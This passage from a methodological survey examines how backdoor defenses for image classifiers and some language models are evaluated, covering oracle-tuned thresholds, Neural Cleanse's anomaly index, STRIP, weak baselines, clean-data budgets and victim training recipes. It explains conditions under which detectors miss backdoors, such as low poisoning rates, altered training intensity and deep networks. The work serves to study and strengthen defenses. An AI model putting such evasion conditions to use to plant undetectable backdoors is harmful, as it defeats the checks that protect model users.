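| Blended | 3.86 points | 5.95 points | 6 of 8 |

The oracle made ANP look less damaging to the model but no more effective. The two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on backdoored models, but in only 35 of 110 on control models. A model without a backdoor has a low ASR at every threshold, so the oracle rule picks whichever threshold happens to give the lowest ASR, often one that barely prunes. Xu and colleagues had predicted in writing that the two rules would agree within one point on BadNets, and they reported that the prediction failed.

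The difference matters to anyone who applies ANP as a precaution, because they do not know which models have backdoors and every clean model they prune has the larger loss.

However, the oracle probably does not explain ANP's place in the rankings. Xu and colleagues used the toolkit's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard to compare twelve defenses, and ANP ranked first on the defense effectiveness rate. That score uses only backdoored models, where the two rules mostly agree.

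An accuracy budget is not a safe rule in itself either. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues let their own version of ANP lower accuracy by at most two points. It removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 models and left an average ASR of 51%. The two experiments differ in network, poisoning rate and code, so the budget may not be the only cause. But its size is another setting a defender has to choose without seeing the ASR. The toolkit's 10% budget allows a model's accuracy to fall from 91% to about 82%, which many users would not accept.

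Knowledge of the attack can also leak by accident, without any tuning. Xu and colleagues found that their code had used the same random stream to pick both the images to poison and the defender's trusted images. The defender was therefore repairing each model with exactly the images that the attacker had altered, now with correct labels. After they fixed the error, successful removals fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48 in their main CIFAR-10 experiment, and from 18 of 32 to none for a version of fine-pruning that prunes only the last convolutional layer. A reader could not have noticed the error from the paper's list of settings.

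### Fixed cut-offs

A cut-off that developers fix in advance uses no knowledge of the attack, but it can still be wrong for the model being tested. The best-known case is Neural Cleanse, which uses a cut-off of 2 for its anomaly index. This index is the distance of the smallest trigger size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median distance of all the sizes from that median. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 turns the median distance into an estimate of the standard deviation, so an index of 2 means that the smallest trigger size is two standard deviations below the median.

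With two classes the index is always 0.67, and three classes are only slightly better. If the sizes are 20, 100 and 110, the distances from the median are 80, 0 and 10. Their median is 10, so the index is 80/14.8, or about 5.4. If the third size is 150 instead, the median distance is 50 and the index drops to about 1.1, so the method passes the model even though the suspicious class has not changed.

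False alarms are more likely with more classes, because the index depends on the smallest size among all the classes and there are more chances for one size to be extreme. According to Qiu and colleagues, an index above 2 is supposed to mean that a model has a backdoor with more than 95% probability. But a single value from a normal distribution is more than two standard deviations below the mean about 2.3% of the time. If the sizes were independent, at least one of ten would fall that low in about 21% of clean models, and at least one of 43 in about 63%.

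Real sizes are not exactly normally distributed or independent, but the measured false alarm rate is also high. Neural Cleanse raised an alarm on 16 of the 50 CIFAR-10 control models that Xu and colleagues report for seven attacks, including 5 of the 11 in the BadNets experiment. The unnecessary repair lowered the accuracy of those five models by an average of 2.71 points.

On deeper networks, Neural Cleanse both flags clean models and misses backdoored ones. Qiu and colleagues tested it on eight combinations of network and dataset, and it succeeded only with VGG19, the shallowest network, on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs, which have 43 classes, it flagged both the clean and the backdoored model for VGG19 and for ResNet101. In the other five combinations it passed both. The anomaly indices of the clean and backdoored models also moved closer together as the networks got deeper, and where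 they nearly coincide, changing the cut-off would not help. Qiu and colleagues suggest that in deep networks the reconstructed trigger looks more like a typical member of the target class than like the real trigger.

How well a cut-off works also depends on the code that computes the score. Xu and colleagues found that the trigger search in their first version of Neural Cleanse could not produce triggers as bright as the real one. With the search corrected and the cut-off still at 2, Neural Cleanse detected all 14 backdoored models, up from 9.

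New defenses still set thresholds at two standard deviations. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) uses a separate vision-language model to check a suspect classifier's predictions as they come in. It places its base threshold two standard deviations below the mean, after correcting for skewed scores. The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that the range covers about 95% of a bell curve and that the value was consistently the best one across two vision-language models and four datasets.

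The first justification needs no knowledge of the attack, although its 95% figure is slightly off. That figure applies to a range with both an upper and a lower limit, whereas a lower limit alone would reject about 2.3% of clean inputs. A defender can check that rate on clean data. The second justification, that the value is the best one, applies only to attacks like those in the test, because finding the best value requires testing different values against attacks.

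### Thresholds set on clean data

Defenders can use the false-alarm rate to set a threshold without relying on a constant or knowledge of the attack. They run the detector on clean inputs, decide what share of them it may wrongly reject, and set the threshold to give that share.

STRIP (2019), which checks inputs while a model is in use, can set its threshold from clean images. It overlays each incoming image with several clean images and measures how much the predictions vary. Predictions for a clean image vary widely, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same label. The defender can measure this variation for, say, 1,000 clean images and set the threshold just above the 30 lowest values to reject 3% of clean inputs.

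Veldanda and Garg ran STRIP at a false-alarm rate of 3%, and their results show the limits of setting the threshold on clean data. STRIP let through 10% of the triggered images with the sunglasses trigger and 18% with a lipstick trigger. For three of the other models, it let through more than 99%. In one of these, the target label depended on the true label, which breaks STRIP's assumption that the trigger always forces the same label. A threshold set on clean data doesn't guarantee how many attacks the detector catches, but it does give the defender the false-alarm rate that the paper reports.

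The same rule works on language models. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a detector for backdoors that switch off a model's safety training when the trigger appears. The main experiments use a measure that needs no threshold. For practical use, the defender scores about 100 prompts without the trigger and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. In tests on other prompts, across two models and two datasets, the detector caught 99% to 100% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of the rest. A deviation of this size from the intended 5% is unsurprising when the threshold is based on only about 100 prompts.

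*BeDKD* (2025), which proposes a defense for text classifiers, recommends a threshold between 0.05 and 0.25 and concludes that a small amount of clean data can determine this range. With a higher threshold, the defense wrongly rejects more clean texts but misses fewer poisoned ones. A defender can therefore use clean data to tell when the threshold is too high, but needs poisoned texts to tell when it is too low. Without them, the defender can choose the highest threshold with a tolerable false-alarm rate.

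### How papers from 2025 and 2026 choose their settings

Some recent papers do give a procedure that a defender could follow. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) removes from a model the internal directions that a backdoor has taken over. The defender starts by removing ten directions and reduces the number only if performance on clean data suffers, because removing too few may leave part of the backdoor in place. Tuning only for accuracy on clean data would favor removing no directions, and this procedure avoids that problem.

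Another setting, an angle threshold, defaults to 50°, based on tests that measured the ASR. This reliance on attack results matters little, since the ASR was 0% anywhere between 30° and 70°. Defenders are also advised to lower the angle if they suspect an attack designed to evade the method, but this advice is less useful because clean data give no sign of such an attack.

Another approach is to compute the threshold from the data. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) selects the part of the training set that it considers safe to learn from. The right share differed considerably across three datasets, so a fixed share that worked on one would have been wrong on another. The method sets its threshold automatically, leaving out images that the model misclassifies, because including them made the selection too small and lowered accuracy. The comparison used only the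 Blended attack, so it shows that the method adapts to different datasets but not whether it adapts to different attacks.

In *CSO-LLM* (2026), the defender copies the suspect language model, fine-tunes some copies on clean data, and plants a known backdoor in others, using a meaningless phrase as the trigger. The defender then chooses the setting that detects the most planted backdoors while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of the "clean" copies.

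This avoids relying on the ASR, which the defender can't observe, but it has two weaknesses. First, the planted backdoor may not resemble the attacker's, and MNTD shows that a threshold learned on a defender's own models can fail on others. Second, if the suspect model has a backdoor, fine-tuning may leave it in the "clean" copies. A setting that correctly detects it there would count as producing false alarms, so the procedure could reject the setting the defender needs.

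Other current papers still set thresholds on the attacks they test. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoors in text-to-image models by looking for objects that do not match the prompt and checking whether they persist when the prompt changes. It flags a prompt if the persistence score exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues tried five values from 0.5 to 0.9999 and chose 0.999 as the best balance of precision and recall. Calculating both measures requires knowing which prompts contain a trigger. Elsewhere the paper says that the approach "avoids hand-tuned thresholds".

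At the chosen value, the detector found 95% of triggered prompts on average and wrongly flagged 15% of clean ones. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 28% depending on the attack. A defender who knew none of the triggers could have raised the threshold until false alarms on clean prompts became tolerable. The paper would then have shown the remaining recall. The detector also has separate branches for changed objects, added patches and changed styles, which match the types of attack in the test.

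*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) is a milder case. The method uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, to split a suspect training set into clean and triggered parts. It needs two thresholds, and the paper supports its defaults of 0.2 and 0.1 with the ASR averaged over 11 attacks, which a defender could not have measured. But the defaults are the same for every attack, which rules out the largest distortion in the invented example above. The average ASR also stayed low over a range of thresholds, and was below 30% even at the worst values in the study.

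### When oracle tuning is acceptable

Oracle tuning can legitimately be used to set an upper bound on how well a defense can work. If a method fails at the best of all the settings tried, it will fail however one chooses among them. Veldanda and Garg's test of Neural Cleanse is informative for this reason. The method still failed in four of the six cases where they supplied the target label, so finding the right class was not its only problem. Oracle tuning would also help to interpret tests at default settings, such as those of Abad and colleagues, by showing whether a defense fails at every setting tried or only at its defaults.

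To compare defenses fairly, researchers must give every method the same help and a similar number of attempts, because the lowest of twenty results is usually lower than the lowest of three. They must also state when settings were chosen with knowledge of the attack. Xu and colleagues mark ANP's threshold as an oracle choice in their tables, but the comparison is still uneven because the toolkit runs plain fine-tuning with one fixed configuration.

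Comparing upper bounds does not show a defender which method to use, even when every method is tuned the same way. Suppose a second invented defense leaves an ASR of 12% against both attacks at every threshold. With oracle tuning, the first defense is better because it leaves only 5%. Without it, the first defense leaves at least 32.5% on average, while the second still leaves 12%. Readers can see this reversal if a paper reports two results for each method, one with settings chosen using the ASR and one with settings chosen by a rule that a defender could follow.

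## Comparisons against weakly tuned baselines

A paper on a new defense usually includes a table in which the new method beats older ones. The table is evidence for the new idea only if the comparison is fair, meaning that each method repairs the same victim models, gets the same amount of trusted data from the same source, and is tuned with the same effort.

Suppose a researcher runs a baseline at a poor setting and it leaves an ASR of *B*<sub>weak</sub>. With the same tuning effort as the new method it would have left *B*<sub>tuned</sub>, and the new method leaves *N*. The reported gain then has two parts:

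$$B_{\text{weak}}-N=\underbrace{(B_{\text{weak}}-B_{\text{tuned}})}_{\text{due to tuning}}+\underbrace{(B_{\text{tuned}}-N)}_{\text{due to the method}}$$

In Wu and Wang's test, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) left an attack success rate 11.25 points lower than plain fine-tuning did with a learning rate of 0.01. Raising the fine-tuning learning rate to 0.02 narrows the gap to 2.50 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.25 points.

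### How published comparisons depart from this

Abad and colleagues counted the baselines in the papers they surveyed and found that five or six is typical. Four of the papers they cite compare with no other defense. Among the five most used baselines, STRIP and fine-pruning rank second and third, and the newest is ABL, from 2021. Old baselines need not be weak, but comparing only with them cannot show whether a method improves on defenses from the past few years.

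Tuning is harder to count because papers describe it in appendices or not at all. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), which introduced FT-SAM, tested plain fine-tuning on 5% of the clean data for 100 epochs, at the learning rate of the victim's original training. The ASR after fine-tuning was 82.22%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning cannot move a model far from its backdoored state. But the learning rate determines how far the model moves, so the experiment supports this conclusion only at the rate it used.

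Researchers often tune a new method more carefully than the baselines they compare it with. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (2024) proposes TSBD, which resets suspicious weights and then fine-tunes the model. The paper reports tests of four learning rates for fine-tuning. The default, 0.01, gave the best overall result. At 0.001, TSBD failed against the Blended and LF (low-frequency trigger) attacks, and at 0.1 it greatly reduced clean accuracy. A later researcher who used TSBD as a baseline at 0.001 would therefore have understated how well it can perform.

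Some papers tune only some of their baselines. *Trap and Replace* (2022) tried five values of ANP's trade-off weight and tuned the noise level of a defense based on differential privacy. It ran NAD and ABL at the best settings from their original papers, on the grounds that the network architectures were the same. Those settings may still fit poorly, since the attack and the clean data may differ. Copying a baseline's published results instead of its settings would be worse, because the two methods would not have been tested on the same models.

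*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023), by contrast, reports a grid search, which tries every combination of a list of values, for four rival methods, including fine-pruning and NAD, and uses the best results. If those results were chosen partly for low ASR, the rivals benefited from oracle tuning, and outperforming them is stronger evidence for the new defense.

### Sixteen methods at their published settings

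Dunnett and colleagues compared old and new methods on a much larger scale, with the same victims and data for each:

| Part of the design | What they tested |
|---|---|
| Methods | Fine-pruning, plain fine-tuning and 14 later methods |
| Attacks | BadNets, Blended, SIG, LF, SSBA, IAB, BPP, WaNet |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (43 classes), Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
| Architectures | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large |
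| Poisoning rates | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Clean-data budgets | 2, 10 or 100 images per class |
| Random selections of clean data | 10 for each budget |

A method that uses clean data and runs on all three datasets needs 288 × 3 × 10 = 8,640 runs. Neural Cleanse ran only on CIFAR-10, because the computation it needs grows with the number of classes. The whole benchmark included 122,236 experiments.

Besides the ASR, Dunnett and colleagues measured two relative losses. Here ACC is clean accuracy, RA is robust accuracy, and "pre" and "post" mean before and after the defense:

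$$\text{ARR}=\frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}-\text{ACC}_{\text{post}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}},\qquad \text{RDR}=\frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}-\text{RA}_{\text{post}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}}$$

The ideal value for both ARR and RDR is zero. If a model's clean accuracy falls from 90% to 81% and it then classifies 63% of triggered images correctly, its ARR is 0.10 and its RDR is 0.30.

No later pruning method had better medians than fine-pruning, which dates from 2018. ANP, BNP, CLP and NPD came close. AWM and RNP, which were meant to improve on ANP, did consistently worse than it.

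Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU beat plain fine-tuning on both median ASR and median RDR, but both lost more clean accuracy. FT-SAM looks for weights at which small changes barely raise the loss, and SAU trains the model to resist image changes that fool the original and the repaired model in the same way. FST had a slightly lower ASR than plain fine-tuning but a worse RDR, and I-BAU did worse on all three measures. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since 2018 is smaller than most papers claim.

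These results depend on the settings, which were BackdoorBench's defaults or the published values. Dunnett and colleagues did not tune the two older methods either, so the comparison does not obviously favor the older methods. ANP probably had an advantage because the toolkit used an oracle to choose its threshold.

However, this benchmark gave fine-tuning defenses 20, 100 or 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, whereas BackdoorBench normally gives them 2,500, and the default settings were not made for such small budgets. With only 20 images, a method with three loss weights may need retuning more than plain fine-tuning does. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that most later methods, used as published, do not reliably beat the old ones, but weaker evidence that the ideas behind the later methods are no better.

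The medians can also hide frequent failures. A defense that leaves an ASR of 2% in 55% of runs and 95% in the rest has a median ASR of 2%. Dunnett and colleagues note that fine-pruning, BNP and CLP have this kind of heavy tail of bad ASRs.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) compares pruning methods on a different set of nine attacks, and ANP left a lower ASR than fine-pruning against all of them. ANP left an ASR of 1.06% against BadNets and 0.33% against Blended, while fine-pruning left 71.71% and 99.99%. The median over the nine attacks was about 3% for ANP and 94% for fine-pruning. ANP usually lost more clean accuracy, and against one adaptive version of Blended it reduced accuracy to 86.48% and still left an ASR of 67.73%. Dunnett and colleagues' finding that ANP is no better than fine-pruning therefore applies to the median over their particular grid.

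### What the learning rate does to plain fine-tuning

The name "plain fine-tuning" does not specify a learning rate. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, showed how much this matters. They kept the ordinary classification loss and changed only the learning rate over time, a method they call super-fine-tuning:

1. The rate rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1, which disrupts the backdoor, and drops back to 0.0003, which lets the model recover its accuracy.
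2. This cycle repeats for about ten epochs.
3. For the remaining epochs, the rate moves between 0.0003 and a much lower peak of 0.001.

Sha and colleagues compared super-fine-tuning with conventional fine-tuning at the learning rate used to train the victim model. Against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, super-fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.8% to 8.1%, while conventional fine-tuning left it at 97.8% after 100 epochs.

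The comparison isolates the learning rate well, but conventional fine-tuning at such a low rate is a weak baseline. In a separate test, Sha and colleagues raised the rate of conventional fine-tuning to a constant 0.1, which removed the backdoor within one epoch but reduced accuracy. The schedule therefore mostly helps to preserve accuracy.

The main experiments also gave the defender a clean copy of the entire training set. With 20% of it, super-fine-tuning still reduced the ASR of Blended on CIFAR-10 to 4.4%, but with 10% the ASR was 95.4%. Sha and colleagues then raised the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3, which restored the defense but lowered that model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. BackdoorBench usually gives the defender only 5% of the training set, so a researcher who ran super-fine-tuning there with the method's default peak rate would quite possibly see it fail.

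Later tests found that fine-tuning also fails when few images are poisoned. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) ran plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at constant learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. It removed BadNets, Blended and SSBA at poisoning rates of 10% and 20%, where even retraining only the last layer brought the ASR below 5%. Both methods failed at poisoning rates of 5% and below. With 1% of the images poisoned, BadNets still had an ASR of 99.83% after fine-tuning.

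Min and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents images. At high poisoning rates, triggered images form a separate cluster, and a small change to the last layer is enough to stop the model from assigning them the target label. At low rates, triggered images mix with clean images of the target class.

Min and colleagues improved fine-tuning by resetting the last layer to random values, freezing it, and training the rest of the network. Across four attacks at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, the average ASR was 15.11%, compared with 74.36% for plain fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was only 0.8 points lower. A paper that claims to beat "fine-tuning" at low poisoning rates should arguably beat this version too.

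Min and colleagues looked mainly at settings that kept clean accuracy near 92%, and they did not try super-fine-tuning's much higher peak learning rates. Their results show that success at a 10% poisoning rate is weak evidence of success at 1%, but they do not refute the results of Sha and colleagues, who poisoned 10% of the images throughout.

### How the clean-data budget changes the result

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the budget directly by varying only the defender's share of the clean training data. They repaired ten CIFAR-10 models containing a BadNets backdoor and ten matching control models without one. Their version of fine-pruning removed the least active 30% of channels in the larger layers and then fine-tuned for ten epochs. Plain fine-tuning also ran for ten epochs, at a learning rate of 0.02. As before, removal counts as successful if the ASR afterward is at most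 5%.

| Clean data | Fine-pruning: accuracy lost by control models | Fine-pruning: successful removals | Fine-tuning: accuracy lost by control models | Fine-tuning: successful removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 points | 9 of 10 | 0.28 points | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 points | 9 of 9 | 0.97 points | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 points | 9 of 9 | 1.06 points | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 points | 10 of 10 | 0.72 points | 6 of 10 |
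| 100% | 0.28 points | 9 of 9 | −0.08 points | 10 of 10 |

The same fine-pruning method lowers accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Xu and colleagues compared this range with the accuracy losses reported in five defense papers, which ran from 0.2 to 3.6 points, excluding cases where accuracy rose. Changing only the amount of data can produce nearly all of that range, even on models with no backdoor.

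Whether fine-tuning works depends on how much data it is given. A paper that used 1% of the data would report complete failure, and one that used 100% would report complete success with no loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the amount of training rather than the data itself. The number of epochs is fixed, so a hundred times as many images means about a hundred times as many training steps. With 1% of the data, fine-tuning barely changes the model, so the model loses little accuracy and keeps the backdoor. A fair comparison should therefore state the number of training steps as well as the number of images.

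In Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark, smaller budgets hurt most fine-tuning methods more than they hurt pruning methods, mainly in clean accuracy and in the recovery of correct labels. The ranking of the two families therefore depends partly on the budget.

An unequal budget can also strengthen a claim if the new method gets less. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares its best method, limited to 1.25% of the clean data, with the strongest baseline at 5%. The new method still had the lower median ASR, although its ASR rose with less data, from 16.3% to 26.9% on a dataset of photographs and from 3.7% to 10.8% on a dataset of traffic signs.

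Defenses given equal amounts of clean data may still not be comparable if the images come from different sources. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the source and distribution of the clean data substantially changed how well defenses worked. It also shows that two defenses with equal clean accuracy may have done different amounts of damage. D3, a recent method, reduced the ASR of one CIFAR-100 model to 0.05% and raised its overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally large classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points.

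### Equal tuning or defaults for everyone

Researchers who want a fair comparison can tune every method equally or run every method at its defaults. Each approach has a weakness.

Using default settings for every method favors those whose defaults were chosen on similar data. TSBD's learning rate of 0.01 was the best of four on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, a 10% poisoning rate and 5% clean data. If a paper compares TSBD with other methods in that same setting and uses defaults for all of them, TSBD gets tuned settings, while the others may get settings chosen for a different setup. Plain fine-tuning has no agreed default, so the researcher has to pick one.

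To tune methods equally, researchers must choose how to measure effort. If they count trials, methods with few settings benefit, because 125 trials can cover 125 values of one setting but only five values each of three settings in every combination. This seems reasonable, since a real defender would face the same difficulty. If they count computing time, fast methods benefit. On a CIFAR-100 model backdoored with BadNets, Sha and colleagues needed 0.997 GPU hours for Neural Cleanse and 0.147 for super-fine-tuning, so equal time would allow almost seven super-fine-tuning trials for each Neural Cleanse trial.

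Xu and colleagues' results make it possible to try both rules on two simple methods. They repaired eight CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor, using 5% of the clean data:

| Method and setting | Successful removals | Accuracy lost in those removals |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 2 of 8 | 1.17 points |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 8 of 8 | 4.28 points |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of channels | 3 of 8 | 0.57 points |
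| Fine-pruning, 20% of channels | 8 of 8 | 1.12 points |
| Fine-pruning, 30% of channels | 8 of 8 | 2.08 points |
| Fine-pruning, 40% of channels | 8 of 8 | 3.43 points |

When each method is run at one fixed setting, the choice of settings determines which method does better. Fine-tuning at 0.05 removes more backdoors than fine-pruning at 10%, but fine-pruning at 30% removes more than fine-tuning at 0.02. At their best settings, both methods remove every backdoor, and fine-pruning loses about a quarter as much accuracy. Tuning therefore reverses the finding that fine-tuning does not work, but fine-pruning is still the better method here. Choosing the settings this way is oracle tuning, so the comparison is between upper bounds.

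Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, avoided that problem by running a grid search for every defense on a model they had poisoned themselves, which a real defender could also do. They compared their new repair method with weight decay, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the new method repaired every model in the study and lost at most 2% accuracy. None of the other defenses matched this. Some gains over old baselines evidently remain when all defenses are tuned equally, although the baselines in this test all date from 2021 or earlier.

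Testing methods at their default settings is more relevant to a defender who will download one and run it. Tuning them equally gives better evidence about which idea works best. A paper that proposes a new idea usually makes a claim about the idea itself, so it needs a comparison with equal tuning.

### Simple methods in tests from 2025 and 2026

In Abad and colleagues' experiments at default settings, NAD, a 2021 variant of fine-tuning, had the best overall balance of clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-100, ahead of several methods from 2022 to 2024. On ImageNet-1K, NAD severely reduced clean accuracy, and only Metasift, which selects clean images before training begins, worked well.

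Xu and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with seven other defenses in BackdoorBench, with 10% of the images poisoned. Against BadNets, fine-tuning succeeded in all 11 runs, as did NAD, ANP, fine-pruning, SAU, I-BAU and ABL. Fine-tuning also reduced the control models' accuracy the least, by 0.13 points, compared with 2.70 for SAU and 5.70 for I-BAU. Tests on BadNets alone would therefore give no reason to recommend a newer defense over fine-tuning.

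Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD together succeeded in 1 of 69 attempts against Blended, LF and two other attacks, while ANP removed Blended from six of eight models. These runs used one fine-tuning configuration, with a learning rate of 0.01, so a higher rate might have done better. But Min and colleagues had found rates of 0.01 to 0.03 sufficient against Blended at the same poisoning rate, on CIFAR-10 and with a closely related network. So the learning rate alone probably does not explain the difference, and how each team trained its victim models may also matter.

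## The training recipe of the attacked model

A description such as "a BadNets model on CIFAR-10" specifies the trigger and the dataset but not the rest of the training recipe. Differences in how the attacked models were trained may explain why plain fine-tuning removed the Blended backdoor in Min and colleagues' experiments but not in Xu and colleagues'.

The number of training epochs, the learning rate and the poisoning rate influence which neurons carry the backdoor, and therefore whether a defense can find or remove it. They also influence how accurate the attacked model is on ordinary images before any defense is applied, and therefore how much the defense seems to reduce that accuracy.

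### How much recipes differ

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) trained its attacked ResNet-18 models for 200 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. BackdoorBench's default recipe trains for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and falls smoothly to almost zero. Summed over all epochs, the learning rate is about 10.6 in the first recipe and 0.5 in the second, so the first can move the weights much farther.

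The lower starting learning rate is still in use. Song and colleagues train their BadNets and WaNet victim models with an initial rate of 0.01 and the same momentum, weight decay and batch size as the 200-epoch recipe.

The same basic training also suits some architectures better than others. In the first BackdoorBench paper, from 2022, Wu and colleagues trained five architectures on clean CIFAR-10 without extras such as data augmentation. Accuracy ranged from 93.90% for PreAct-ResNet18 to 64.69% for EfficientNet-B3. EfficientNet-B3 misclassifies more than a third of ordinary images even without an attack, so a defense that includes further training has a lot of room to raise its accuracy.

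### Early tests with other recipes

Veldanda and Garg gave an early warning in 2020 that fine-pruning can fail when the attacked model is trained with different hyperparameters. The defense relies on the trigger activating neurons that stay inactive on clean images, and its developers had observed this in models trained with a single set of hyperparameters. Veldanda and Garg varied the learning rate, batch size, initial weights, preprocessing and optimizer, and found models in which the backdoor neurons also respond to clean images. Fine-pruning then failed on the sunglasses backdoor that it had removed in the original fine-pruning paper. In their comparison of defenses, it lowered the ASR for that trigger only from 99.98% to 95.97%.

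They were looking for recipes that broke the assumption, so the result shows that such recipes exist but not how common they are. They also do not report which setting was responsible.

Qiu and colleagues examined the poisoning rate in their tests of ABS. ABS stimulates neurons one at a time, selects the ten that push the output most strongly toward one label, constructs a trigger for each, and tries each trigger on other clean images. The released code classifies a model as backdoored if any of these triggers works on more than 88% of those images.

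Qiu and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, with 50%, 11%, 1.5% or none of the images poisoned. ABS missed even the nearly perfect backdoors at 11%. Its scores at 11% and 1.5% were so close to those of clean models that a lower cut-off would not have helped much. The ABS developers listed poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50% but reported only one score, which was always at or near 100%. Qiu and colleagues could not tell which rate produced that score, and only their own results at 50% matched it.

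A likely explanation is that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, which is what ABS looks for, while lighter poisoning spreads it over many. In a second experiment that supports this, Qiu and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 50% but started from a clean model and allowed its weights to change only slightly. The attack success rate stayed above 99.7%. On CIFAR-10, ABS gave the backdoored ResNet-18 a score of 21.8% and the clean one 21.2%, and it gave the backdoored VGG16 56.0% and the clean one 57.7%. So the poisoning rate alone does not determine whether ABS works. The clean scores also differ so much between the two networks that a single cut-off of 88% is hard to justify.

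### MNTD and half-trained models

MNTD, the detector that learns from thousands of small "shadow" models, turned out to depend on how long the inspected models had trained. To save computing time, its released code fully trains neither the shadow models nor the models used to test the detector. The shadow models train for 100 epochs on 2% of the data, and the test models train for 4 epochs on 50%. On CIFAR-10, both come to 1,000 training steps, after which the clean shadow models average only about 39% accuracy and the clean test models about 61%.

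Qiu and colleagues left the detector unchanged and varied how they trained the test models. The detector's AUC was 96% on CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers. It fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the clean models trained for 8 epochs instead of 4. With blended triggers, it fell to 65% when the backdoored models trained for 1 epoch instead of 4. Training the clean models with smaller batches or more data also lowered the AUC.

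All these changes gave the clean models more training relative to the backdoored ones. Qiu and colleagues concluded that the detector gives better-trained models higher scores. With the same settings, the backdoored models score higher, probably because a network quickly learns the simple link between trigger and label, even when it has barely learned the rest of the task.

Training clean and backdoored models for different lengths of time could make a test unfair, so Qiu and colleagues also trained 40 VGG11 networks to convergence, half of them with a backdoor. With 50 epochs for every model, the AUC was 43.2%. With 100 epochs for the clean models, it was 13.3%, which means that the detector scored the clean model higher than the backdoored one in about 87% of pairs. The sample is small, and the detector was trained on a different architecture, which may explain part of the failure. But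 downloaded models are usually fully trained, and the original test did not include any fully trained models.

### Training intensity in language models

The same dependence appears in language models. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted backdoors in a text classifier with moderate, heavier and lighter training on the poisoned data. They tested three detectors on two datasets with three kinds of trigger. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, both heavier and lighter training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. Whether heavier or lighter training had the larger effect depended on the detector.

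Public benchmarks for such detectors draw the victims' settings from a typical range, so a high score is mainly evidence that a detector works on moderately trained victims. Yan and colleagues present their test as something an attacker could exploit, which makes it close to an adaptive attack. But an attacker who knew nothing about the detectors could also choose such a recipe by chance. The study covers one fairly small model and two binary classification tasks, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect is in the much larger models now in use.

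### One defense with two results

Xu and colleagues encountered the problem in 2026 when they ran two of the simplest repair methods, plain fine-tuning and NAD, in both BackdoorBench and their own code. They used the same defense settings in both, with a learning rate of 0.01, 100 epochs and 5% of the clean data. The attack was BadNets with a 3×3-pixel patch.

Fine-tuning succeeded on all 11 victim models in the BackdoorBench setup but on only one of eight in the paper's own setup. A researcher using the BackdoorBench setup would conclude that fine-tuning is enough against BadNets, while one using the other setup would have a weak baseline that almost any new method could beat.

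To look for the cause, Xu and colleagues used their own code to train new victim models with parts of BackdoorBench's recipe. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) after each defense.

| Where the victims trained | Epochs | Starting learning rate | Victims | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | 100 | 0.01 | 11 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Own setup | 40 | 0.1 | 8 | 36.9% | 48% |
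| Own setup, new learning rate | 40 | 0.01 | 3 | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| Own setup, new learning rate and epochs | 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 2.0% | 2.4% |

With both changes, the two setups give nearly the same results. With only the learning rate changed, fine-tuning succeeded on one of three victims and NAD on none. A version of fine-pruning that prunes only the last convolutional layer shows the same pattern. It failed in all 88 attempts on the original victims, at every pruning level from 10% to 95%, but left an ASR of 11.9% after the first change and 2.0% after the second.

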